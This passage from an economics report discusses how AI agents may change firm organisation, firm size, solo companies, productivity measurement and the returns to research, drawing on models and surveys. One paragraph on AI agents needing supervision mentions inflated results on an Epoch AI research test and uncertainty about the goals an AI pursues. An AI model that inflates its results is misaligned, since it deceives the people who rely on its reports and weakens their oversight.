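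Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. He concludes that compute eventually does all of the bottleneck work, but people may keep doing some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated" because it may not be essential for future growth. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports and religious services as work that customers may still want a person to do, though economic theory cannot predict how much they will pay for it.

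## Why knowledge work is organised in firms and what AI agents change

Most growth models, including those that predict wages under AI, treat the firm as a single equation that relates output to capital, labour and compute. The equation leaves out which workers handle which problems and whom they can ask when stuck, although managers spend much of their time on such questions.

Chatterji and colleagues suggest describing a firm as a network instead, in which work passes through many steps and managers choose the route. A faster step raises output only if the steps after it can keep up. If AI doubles the number of designs an engineering firm draws but its test laboratory is already full, the designs pile up, whereas faster testing would raise output at once. Chatterji and colleagues therefore expect larger gains from speeding up steps near the end of a process. They do not solve their model,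 but other economists have worked out one part of it in detail: how people who know different amounts divide problems among themselves.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Codified knowledge, such as a recipe or a tax table, is written down, so anyone who can read it can use it. Tacit knowledge is what someone can use but cannot write down as rules, such as a senior lawyer's sense that a case will go badly. Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell".

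Chatterji and colleagues retell a well-known example that the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka gave in 1991. In 1985, engineers at the Matsushita Electric Company were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but its dough baked unevenly. They X-rayed dough kneaded by the machine and by a professional baker, and learned nothing useful. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, then spent months as an apprentice to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. She noticed that he stretched and twisted the dough in a particular way, and practised the motion herself. After another year of trials, she and the engineers got the machine to copy it.

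In Romer's terms, Matsushita turned the baker's skill, which could be used in only one kitchen at a time, into a design that any number of machines could use at once. Later engineers could also improve the design, because they had a description of what the baker did.

This kind of translation is slow, and firms never attempt it for most of what their staff know. Until recently, it also limited automation, because programmers could only automate work that someone could spell out step by step. A company can use know-how that stays tacit only during the working hours of the people who have it.

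### Workers, experts and exceptions

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano showed how a firm can make the most of its experts' time. Less knowledgeable people do the ordinary work and pass the problems they cannot solve to the experts, who spend all their time on these exceptions. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, had described his own job in 1924 as working on exceptions.

In a simple version of the model, each person has one unit of time and can use it to tackle one problem. A worker solves a share z of the problems that come up. Each request for help takes h units of an expert's time, even if the expert turns out not to know the answer. The number of workers n that keeps one expert fully busy is then given by

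h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Suppose each worker faces one problem a day and solves 80 percent of them, and each request for help takes half of an expert's day. Ten workers then leave two problems unsolved, which take up the expert's day. If the expert can solve 95 percent of all problems, the team solves 9.5 out of ten. If everyone worked alone, the ten workers would solve 8 and the expert 0.95, for a total of 8.95.

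The same eleven people therefore produce 6 percent more when they work as a firm. National statistics would count this gain as TFP, although nobody has had a new idea about the product. The gain depends on quick communication. If each request took 0.8 units of time, an expert could serve only about six workers and would do slightly better working alone.

Firms also make expertise more valuable. An expert who goes from solving 95 percent of problems to solving 99 percent adds 0.04 to output when working alone, but 0.4 with a team of ten. This explains why companies pay so much for slightly more knowledge at the top, and why they keep routine work away from experts.

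### What happens when firms can rent knowledge

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this model. A firm can rent compute and turn each unit into an AI agent. All agents have the same knowledge because they are copies of one system. Autonomous AI can carry out projects alone and advise people, while non-autonomous AI can only advise.

The effects also depend on how much the AI knows compared with people. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as a worker did before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as an expert did. The same system could therefore be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poor one, where people need less knowledge to become experts.

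If there are more AI agents than people can team up with, some autonomous agents must work alone, so the rent for an agent equals what it produces by itself. In the same case, non-autonomous agents cannot work alone, so some compute lies idle and the rent falls to zero.

In their illustrations, people's knowledge ranges evenly from solving nothing to solving everything, and help costs half a unit of time. Basic AI solves 42.5 percent of problems and advanced AI 85 percent. Solving the model for these values gives the following incomes, measured in solved problems:

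| | Person who can solve nothing | Person who can solve half | Person who can solve everything | Average for all people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

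Basic autonomous AI hurts the people who know least. It competes with them for routine work, and the best experts stop helping them and supervise AI agents instead. A person who can solve nothing used to get help from someone who could solve 76 percent of problems, and now gets it from someone who can solve 53 percent. The most knowledgeable person supervises about 3.5 AI agents, which together solve 3.5 problems and cost 1.5 in rent, leaving that person an income of 2. Some former workers become experts because there is now so much routine work to supervise.

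Advanced autonomous AI instead moves some experts back to ordinary work, because it makes expert advice cheap. The least knowledgeable people now gain, and so do the most knowledgeable, who still have AI agents to supervise. People who know about as much as the AI always lose from autonomous AI. A person who can solve 85 percent of problems earns 1.00 without AI and 0.85 with the advanced version.

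AI autonomy matters a lot to the least knowledgeable people because it changes the price of advice. With advanced AI as an adviser, even a person who knows nothing can solve 85 percent of problems. If the AI can only advise, its time is free and the person keeps the full 0.85 of output. If it is autonomous, the half unit of time it spends on advice could have produced 0.43 elsewhere, so the person must pay that much for it. The most knowledgeable people face competition from AI that can only advise, and it cannot take over routine work for them.

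Output is always higher with autonomous AI because no compute lies idle. In this example, with three AI agents per person, advanced autonomous AI would raise output per person to about 3.3, compared with 0.87 if the AI could only advise. But the owners of the compute would receive 2.55 of the 3.3, and people would earn less from their work on average than with advice-only AI. Ide and Talamàs describe regulators' choice as a trade-off between output and equality. In the example, a rule against autonomy would also change total pay, raising it if the AI is advanced and lowering it if the AI is basic.

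### How well the model fits

Ide and Talamàs use their model to reconcile two sets of findings that seem to conflict. Several studies found that AI assistants that only gave advice helped the least skilled workers most. In one company's customer support centre, for example, an assistant made newer staff considerably more productive but barely helped experienced staff. However, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, job advertisements fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives, as the model predicts for basic autonomous AI. The job data are weaker evidence, because interest rates were rising in the same period and ChatGPT could then do little by itself.

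The model assumes that nobody does research and that everyone's knowledge is fixed, including the AI's. It therefore predicts a one-time rise in output but can't be used to predict the growth rate. In the production function where intelligence appears both inside F and in A(I), the model describes only the part inside F.

Because the model assumes that knowledge is fixed, it also cannot show a possible loss of expertise over time. People acquire tacit knowledge by practising, often next to someone more experienced. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts had less and less contact with senior partners as AI took over the tasks they used to do together. If juniors no longer learn the trade, a firm may have fewer experts in twenty years.

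The model also ranks all problems on a single scale of difficulty, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. Current AI does not fit this assumption. In November 2026 a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but none of the AI models in Epoch AI's test that month met the employee standard on any task.

Ide and Talamàs show that the most knowledgeable people would also lose if AI could solve every problem, so their gains depend on AI leaving some unsolved. They also find that if there were more compute than work to do, everyone who knew less than the AI would become unemployed. Transformative AI would be much closer to these two cases than to the ones in the table.

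### Know-how that copies itself

AI systems also have tacit knowledge. They learn from examples, and often neither they nor their developers can state the rules they follow. Chatterji and colleagues call this machine-tacit knowledge. It is easier to pass on than human tacit knowledge. Tanaka needed months beside the baker to pick up a single motion, while a firm can pass on everything an AI learned in training by copying its weights, the numbers that store this knowledge.

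A modern Matsushita might film the baker, train a robot on the recordings and load the result into every machine it sells, without anyone discovering the twist. That would be much faster, but the company's engineers would have no description of the technique to improve on or apply to noodles. Chatterji and colleagues therefore think it is unclear whether putting knowledge into words will become more or less valuable. They suggest that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, could become a new way of codifying knowledge. In a January 2026 talk that drew on their work, Talamàs warned managers of an "efficiency trap", in which a firm uses AI without learning anything from it.

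The same uncertainty affects the growth models. In Romer's equation, each discovery helps all later researchers because they can read about it. A discovery that exists only in the weights of one company's model makes that company more productive but adds little to what others can build on. Discoveries made with AI could then raise output but help later research less than human discoveries did, which would mean a higher β, though nobody has measured whether this is happening.

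### Why firms have a size at all

Garicano's model explains why people work in teams, but a team does not have to be a company, because the expert could sell answers to independent workers. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market costs money. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the work. Organising the work inside a firm avoids some of these costs but adds others, because managers can coordinate only a limited amount of work. A firm grows until organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

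Suppose that buying an activity from another company adds $300 to its price, and that doing it inside adds $3 for every activity the firm already runs. The firm will then take on 100 activities. AI should reduce both costs, and the result depends on which falls more:

| | Extra cost of buying outside | Extra cost inside, per existing activity | Size of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300 | $3.00 | 100 activities |
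| AI mainly improves markets | $30 | $1.50 | 20 activities |
| AI mainly improves management | $150 | $0.30 | 500 activities |

If both costs fell by the same percentage, firms would stay the same size, although the economy would save a lot of money.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could make markets cheaper to use. Finding suppliers, haggling and checking that people keep their promises mostly involve words and data, so agents could do these tasks at very low cost. An agent can ask a thousand suppliers for a quote where a purchasing manager would ask three, and it can negotiate for months because it costs little to run. Firms also keep some work in-house to protect trade secrets, but Chatterji and colleagues note that this reason would weaken if AI could uncover the secrets anyway.

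Cheap agents can also make markets work worse. According to Shahidi and colleagues, many employers have received several times as many job applications since AI made it easy to tailor them, and an application no longer shows that the applicant wants the job. Charging for messages or requiring proof of identity could help, but both bring back some of the expense and effort that AI had removed. Shahidi and colleagues also note that price differences between sellers persisted after the arrival of the internet, contrary to what many economists expected, partly because sellers found new ways to make prices hard to compare.

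For now, firms also have a role unrelated to knowledge, because they can be held responsible for what their AI agents do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that a company has to register before it can sue or be sued, and that no comparable system exists for AI agents. A supplier who deals with an unknown agent may therefore have nobody to sue if the deal goes wrong.

### Limits on size that apply only to people

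Hadfield and Koh also argue that firms could become much larger. Economists have usually attributed the limits on a firm's size to the limits of its human workers. People can share only a little of what they know, and they do it slowly. Most would also rather work less, so someone has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their developers can try to design them not to shirk.

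Size could even become an advantage. The data AI agents produce as they work can be used to improve them, and a firm can give each improvement to every copy it runs at once. A firm with more agents would then have lower costs, which would let it grow further. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which companies can merge to combine their abilities. In this model, as the cost of organising falls, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries.

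The claim that AI agents need no supervision is the weakest part of this argument, and Hadfield and Koh qualify it themselves. Developers cannot specify everything they want from an AI, just as an employer cannot put everything into a contract, so nobody can be sure what goal the AI is pursuing. The inflated results in Epoch AI's research test resemble an incentive problem that a manager would recognise. Firms still have to pay people to look for such behaviour, and this cost may grow with the number of agents.

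Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand employees each make a small error of judgement, the errors partly cancel out, but a thousand copies of one agent may all be wrong in the same direction. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that took about $1 trillion off the value of shares in 15 minutes. A firm that depends on one AI system may therefore want to keep some people, or a different system, to check the AI's decisions.

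### How much a headquarters can know

The extreme case of a large firm is an economy run from one office, which Hayek thought impossible because knowledge is so scattered. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, separate his objection into two obstacles. Much local knowledge is tacit, so it cannot be communicated to headquarters, and no one there could process it all even if it were.

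Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, for example those of a café chain. A manager who owns the café works harder at learning what the neighbourhood likes, because that effort still pays if the relationship with the chain breaks down. Central ownership weakens this incentive but lets headquarters coordinate the cafés. If the local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, local ownership is always better. Once AI can record and transfer it, central ownership is better in a large chain if roughly

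coordination gain > (number of cafés / cafés headquarters can oversee) × (1 + a)

The coordination gain is the factor by which central control multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and a is the share of that value the manager could achieve alone. For a chain of 100 cafés and a = 0.2, the coordination gain has to exceed 12 for central control to be worthwhile if headquarters can oversee only ten cafés. The threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can oversee 50, and to 1.2 if it can oversee all of them. AI that reads sales data from every café could therefore make central control worthwhile even if coordination brings only a modest benefit.

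Earlier computers had such effects in retail. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this as early evidence for their prediction. It shows that better information can favour large chains, but lower transport costs and cheap imports also helped them. None of these changes involved AI that could do the work of headquarters.

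In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. In a franchise, the local work is often already written down in a manual, while much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. If AI supplied that knowledge to anyone, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does and would have less reason to join one. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. His argument depends on many people having access to good AI at a low price. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is stronger if a few companies keep the best systems to themselves.

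Even a very capable planner would lack some of the information that Hayek had in mind. People often do not know what they want until they see it. Shahidi and colleagues describe a home buyer who keeps choosing houses near parks without ever having said they wanted a park nearby. They expect AI to become good at interpreting what people express, but wishes that people cannot put into words may stay hidden. Some decisions also have to be made locally because signals take time to travel, which is why a rover on Mars has to steer itself. Firms and markets would become unnecessary only if AI overcame nearly all of these limits, and present systems are far from doing so.

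### Million-dollar companies without employees

Company size is one of the few parts of this debate with data already available. Thousands of people who run a business alone now take in more than $1 million a year, and their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to an analysis by the payments company Stripe that was first published in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 and reported in Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*. Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026) reports that the number taking in more than $10 million almost tripled.

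In December 2025, Ben Broca started a company in California that sells AI tools to other entrepreneurs. By the following summer it had 10,000 paying customers and expected revenue of about $10 million for the year, and Broca had never hired anyone. AI answers his emails, writes and repairs the code, and issues refunds when something goes wrong. In Ide and Talamàs's terms, Broca is an expert whose workers are all AI agents.

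Such companies are still rare. According to Sina Finance, 29.8 million Americans work for themselves without employees, with a combined output of $1.7 trillion, or 6.8 percent of GDP. That is an average of about $57,000 each, and most of these businesses have nothing to do with AI. In June 2026, Bilanz's *Solo-Unicorn* (2026) still described a billion-dollar company with one employee as something that could soon exist.

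The gains have also gone mainly to the best performers. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* looks at founders who set up a company alone through Atlas, Stripe's service for registering companies. Between 2024 and 2025, the median founder's revenue in the first six months fell 23 percent, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19 percent. Top founders made 61 times as much as the median one, up from 34 times four years earlier. This matches the prediction that autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people. But the median would also fall if AI made it easier to start a company and many people with weaker ideas did so.

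Part of the doubling may come from businesses that switched to Stripe from other payment companies, since Stripe counts only its own customers. Government figures can also mislead. *The Age of the Solopreneur* explains that until 2022 the US Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain income had employees. When the Bureau raised these income limits, the number of high-earning businesses counted as having no employees jumped, though the businesses themselves had not changed. Comparing figures from before and after the change therefore greatly exaggerates the trend.

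High revenue per person can also mislead, because a company without employees buys work from others that it would otherwise do itself. If a founder takes in $10 million and pays $6 million for AI, computing and advertising, the company has added at most $4 million to GDP, and thousands of people at its suppliers helped to produce the rest. Coase would see this as a shift from organising work to buying it. The shift fits the prediction that AI makes markets easier to use, at least for software and other digital products.

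So far, these companies seem to be appearing alongside larger ones rather than replacing them. The Peak's *solopreneur businesses are on the rise* reports that the share of new US businesses likely to have no employees rose sharply between 2023 and 2025, while the formation of traditional businesses stayed about flat. Very small and very large firms could both become more common, since AI can help founders work without staff and help large companies coordinate more staff. A founder who starts alone also has an advantage over an established company because there are no old procedures to change.

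## Why firms must reorganise before AI raises their output

An established company has to change its procedures while still serving customers, and the people who could redesign the work are usually busy doing it. Most of the growth models described so far leave out the cost of reorganising, so in them AI adds to output as soon as it is cheap enough to use. In practice, a firm may pay for the change for years before it gains anything, and official statistics may understate its productivity during that time.

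### Capital without physical form

Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as work processes, data, software and trained staff. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the example of a company that starts to sell online. Besides writing the software, it has to hire different people, work out new procedures and teach its customers to stop ordering in person.

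The idea of selling online is nonrival, but the company's way of doing it is much less portable because it fits one set of products, staff and customers. A competitor who copied the manual would still have to retrain everyone. Equipment is easier to move than procedures or staff, since a firm can resell a server but not its working habits. Chatterji and colleagues note that a firm also does not fully own its intangible capital, because employees take some of it with them when they leave.

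Accountants record a server as an asset but the wages of people who redesign work as an expense. US statisticians count software and research as capital but leave out most spending on training and reorganisation.

### The productivity J-curve

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 of output a year. If it adopts AI and moves ten of them to redesigning work for two years, the other 90 produce $9 million a year instead of $10 million. Since the firm still employs 100 people, its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the new procedures are worth what they cost, the ten employees create $1 million of assets a year, and the firm's true output is still $10 million.

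In the third year, all ten return to ordinary work. Suppose the AI and the new procedures together raise output to $11.5 million. Measured productivity is 15 percent above its starting point, but this overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the $2 million spent on redesign. Repaying that sum over ten years at 10 percent interest takes about $325,000 a year, or 3 percent of the original output, so the true gain is about 12 percent.

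| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | $10 million | $9 million | $11.5 million |
| New procedures, which they do not count | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 112 |

Measured productivity first dips below true productivity and later rises above it, roughly forming a J on a graph. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the productivity J-curve and expect it with any general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions.

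For a whole economy, their model gives

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here s is the share of output that firms visibly invest in the technology, and m is the hidden investment that accompanies each visible dollar. Suppose firms visibly invest 1 percent of output, each of those dollars requires $3 of reorganisation, investment grows 30 percent a year and the capital stock grows 10 percent. Measured TFP growth is then 0.6 percentage points too low. If investment growth later slows to 5 percent while the capital stock still grows 10 percent, measured growth is 0.15 percentage points too high. The error disappears once investment and capital grow equally fast, even if firms keep reorganising.

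m is hard to estimate because nobody records hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its visible assets cost, the difference may reflect hidden assets. In data on listed US companies from 1961 to 2017, each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, while each dollar of accumulated research was associated with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on the method.

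Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) adjusted US total factor productivity for the intangibles that accompany computers and software. They estimated that its level was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. By their estimates, official growth was therefore about 0.3 percentage points a year too low over that period. They found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

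These estimates could be too high because share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' hopes, whereas the model assumes competition and accurate prices. The theory is also hard to test, because the upturn may take so long that a few disappointing years would neither refute nor confirm it. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers had not shown up in productivity statistics, and thirty years later the estimated gap was still widening.

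### What electric motors did for factories

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying electricity to New York in 1882. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) summarises the historian Paul David's findings about the factories that later switched to electricity. Older factories had one central source of power, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced this source with electricity and kept the same layout, which saved a little money. The large gains came when they reinvented the layout, which took a generation. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work, and this eventually made the assembly line possible.

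Farming changed in a similar way. The tractor mattered far more than driving to market, which is how a farmer in 1885 might have expected to use a motor vehicle. But the tractor needed new ploughs, wheels that fitted between rows of cotton or corn, grain silos for larger harvests and mechanics to repair it. Bryan notes that even thirty years later, many of the benefits had not arrived.

Electrification is good evidence that reorganisation can delay the gains from a useful technology. It is weaker evidence for the dip in the J-curve, because productivity would also have grown slowly if few factories had motors. Separating the two explanations would require the financial accounts of individual factories during their rebuilding. Historians also chose electricity because it succeeded, and a technology that required expensive reorganisation but brought little benefit would have looked much the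 same in its first decade.

Bryan expects AI agents to need more reorganisation than chatbots did. An employee can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers affects what he calls the firm's architecture, the features that are hard to change, such as reporting lines, reputation and licences. He lists five conditions for using an agent, from easiest to hardest:

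1. The firm can explain the task to the agent.
2. The agent tries to do what the firm asked.
3. The result is still good when the agent deals with other agents and people.
4. The agent gets the information and help it needs.
5. Customers, suppliers and regulators allow it to act.

Better AI can take care of the first two. The others depend partly on people who may have reasons to resist. For example, workers may hide how much time a new tool saves them, and a manager may refuse to sign a 20,000-page contract that only an AI can read.

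### Long chains and short ones

How much a firm has to change also depends on the number of steps in its work. Chatterji and colleagues expect the first gains near the end of the chain, where fewer later steps can hold up the extra work. If each later step has a 70 percent chance of handling the extra work, a step with one step after it has a 70 percent chance of raising output. With eight steps after it, the chance falls to 6 percent.

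The rule has an exception. A faster last step is useless if no work is waiting for it, so the location of the bottleneck matters most. For example, a company whose salespeople already sell everything its factory makes gains nothing from better sales software.

Data on where firms use AI only partly fit the prediction. TechInformed, citing a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among US firms that use AI, 52 percent use it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. Sales comes late in the chain, but strategy comes at the beginning. Firms may have started with the tasks that consist mostly of writing.

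Chatterji and colleagues also argue that long chains of steps are expensive to change. A ten-step process has nine handovers, and each relies on habits at both ends, such as how a form is laid out or when a file arrives. A firm that adds AI to one step can keep most of these habits. To get the full benefit, it may have to design a new process, and the people who can do that are often needed for current production. If many firms want such people at once, their pay rises and more of them move out of current production.

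A new firm has no old process to keep running, so it can build a shorter one from the start, though it still needs to train staff and win customers. Survey evidence for this advantage is mixed. In the United Kingdom, older firms are less likely to use AI than younger ones, but larger firms are more likely to use it than smaller ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports US Census data up to early October 2026, in which 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. Large firms have more departments in which somebody might use AI, so these figures do not show which firms have reorganised most. Even if new firms have an advantage, they employ few people at first, so national output would rise only as they grew.

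### Could AI do the reorganising?

New processes usually take many years to build. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI agents might shorten this time if they could build their own intangible capital, such as shared records and ways of coordinating with each other. If agents did four fifths of the redesign at the firm with 100 employees, the firm would move two people to that work instead of ten. Its measured productivity would then fall by 2 percent instead of 10, not counting the cost of renting the agents.

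The redesign might also finish sooner, depending on why it takes two years. If ten people need that long to write procedures and software, agents might finish in weeks. If customers have to get used to a new service or a regulator has to approve it, agents can't speed up the redesign much. The suggestion is therefore most convincing for work that agents do among themselves and least so for the last three of Bryan's conditions. Chatterji and colleagues offer it as a possibility and cite no firm in which it has happened.

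### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ordinary firms. It uses surveys that asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the surveys and a university ran the fourth. In the US and British surveys, staff recruited executives by telephone to confirm their identities and did not pay them, which avoids the impostors common in paid online surveys.

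| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| No effect on productivity in the past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Average effect on employment so far | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Expected gain in productivity over the next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

On average, executives thought AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29 percent over three years. This figure is approximate because they chose from five answers, and the researchers counted every "small" effect as 2.5 percent and every "large" one as 7.5 percent. It is close to the 0.3 percent gain in TFP that Korinek and colleagues calculated for the United States in mid-2026 using a different method.

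The effect is small partly because people use AI so little. Executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week, and employees in a parallel US survey reported about 1.8 hours. If AI makes someone 25 percent faster for 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week, that person gets about 1 percent more done. The firm gains less than that if some of the saved time does not lead to more sales.

These executives expected a much larger effect over the following three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 percent and reducing employment by 0.7 percent. They have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But that is weak evidence that they can predict the effect of AI, because nobody observes that effect separately from everything else that changes in a firm. British executives raised their productivity forecast from 1.5 to 1.9 percent during 2025.

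European evidence beyond this survey is thinner. Yotzov and colleagues cite Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that as of 2024 chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark, for individual workers or for whole workplaces. That study measured pay and jobs rather than output, and it predates most use of agents. They also cite Misch and colleagues, who estimate that AI will raise European TFP by about 1.1 percent over five years, but this is a projection from Acemoglu's task-based method rather than a measurement of what firms have gained.

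### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys far more companies, sending questions to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of this survey, found that only 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, compared with 78 percent in the executive survey. The 18 percent figure counts a shop with three employees as much as a large bank. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 percent. The Census question also covers only the previous two weeks, while the executive survey set no such limit and offered a list of technologies that included robotics and image generation.

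The Census series is better for tracking change over time. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent a year later, according to figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the last two surveys, the Bureau asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence because of an executive order, but the share hardly changed. Older figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

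Use within firms is also narrow. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The economist Alex Tabarrok reports in *AI and Employment* (2026) that 95.7 percent of firms in the Census survey said AI had not affected their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3 percent said it had raised employment and 2.0 percent said it had lowered it.

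### US productivity since 2019

National productivity has grown faster than these reports suggest. In December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of growth in output per hour for the year to the third quarter from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. Output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Growth has therefore returned to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent.

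AI probably explains little of the 0.8-point acceleration in productivity growth. If executives are right that it added 0.29 percent to productivity over three years, it contributed about 0.1 points a year, an eighth of the acceleration. The timing also fits poorly. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023, but that September only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics credited firms' heavy investment in equipment and research, and workers staying in their jobs longer and becoming better at them.

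Productivity figures for a single quarter are almost useless for judging the effect of AI. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 4.9 percent in the third. Changes in how firms use AI could not explain such a swing within six months.

Differences between industries are slightly more informative. Manufacturing output per hour fell 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, so the productivity gains must have come from other industries. AI use is highest in information, professional services and finance. However, manufacturing productivity has barely grown since 2007, so its slowdown began long before firms had AI tools.

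### A J-curve, a small effect or an early stage

Most of the evidence best fits the explanation that AI adoption is still at an early stage. Few firms use AI widely, people use it for an hour or two a week, and the reported gains are about as small as one would expect from such light use. If this explanation is right, gains should grow as people use AI for more of their work.

The J-curve has less support so far. Firms going through an expensive reorganisation should report lower productivity, but in all four countries more executives reported a gain than a loss. Executives might not count staff time spent on redesign as an effect of AI, though, and a small dip would not show up in national data. If firms that use AI employ a third of all workers and devote 1 percent of staff time to redesign, measured output is only about 0.3 percent lower. Other changes since 2023 could easily have outweighed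 that.

No one can yet rule out that AI's effect on ordinary firms will stay small. If firms that have already reorganised and use AI heavily still gain little after several years, more time will probably not help the rest. The executives' forecasts can also be checked, since Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If US firms still report gains of a few tenths of a percent at the end of 2028, rather than the 2.3 percent they expected, the case for a small effect will be much stronger.

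To detect a J-curve, economists would have to follow the same firms before, during and after reorganisation. The Census Bureau has begun to collect some of the data they need, asking firms in its latest AI supplement about training, changes to workflows and new investment in technology (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Economists could link these answers to each firm's later output per hour. If the J-curve is real, the firms that changed their workflows most should first fall behind similar firms and then overtake them.

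## Who earns the return on ideas when AI makes them cheap

A firm that reorganises around AI, or uses it to invent a product, keeps the extra profit only until its rivals can do the same. Private research depends on appropriability, which is how much of an idea's value its creator can keep as profit.

AI could reduce appropriability, the share of an idea's value that its creator captures. It lowers the cost of finding an idea, but it may also lower the cost of copying one or inventing around it. Imitators would then arrive sooner and push prices down to cost, and firms that expected this would spend less on research. Chatterji and colleagues think that transformative AI might end the problem of ideas getting harder to find, but that firms would then struggle with "realizing any profits from those ideas". If so, cheap AI researchers would speed up growth less than most models predict.

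### Ten times cheaper, but copied within a year

Suppose a new product earns its inventor $2 million a year until imitators arrive, and nothing after that. At 5 percent interest, this profit is worth $15.4 million at the start if imitators take ten years to arrive, and $1.9 million if they take one. Before AI, finding the idea and bringing it to market costs $10 million.

| | Cost | Lead over imitators | Value of the profit | Gain or loss | Yearly profit needed to break even |
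|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | 10 years | $15.4 million | +$5.4 million | $1.3 million |
| AI cuts the whole cost tenfold | $1 million | 1 year | $1.9 million | +$0.9 million | $1.05 million |
| AI cuts half of the cost tenfold | $5.5 million | 1 year | $1.9 million | −$3.6 million | $5.8 million |
| The same, but copying is slower | $5.5 million | 5 years | $8.7 million | +$3.2 million | $1.3 million |

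Research is still profitable in the second row. The gain per product is much smaller, but each dollar of research now returns $1.90 instead of $1.54. With its old budget, the firm could develop ten products and gain about $9 million, if it can find ten that are equally good. A shorter lead therefore doesn't reduce research as long as costs fall about as fast.

The argument holds in the third row, where AI makes the idea cheap but the firm still has to pay for trials or tooling. This case is common because most of firms' research spending goes to development. But the argument also assumes that imitators can skip the expensive physical work. If they have to run their own trials and build their own factories, they may need five years to catch up, and the project becomes profitable again.

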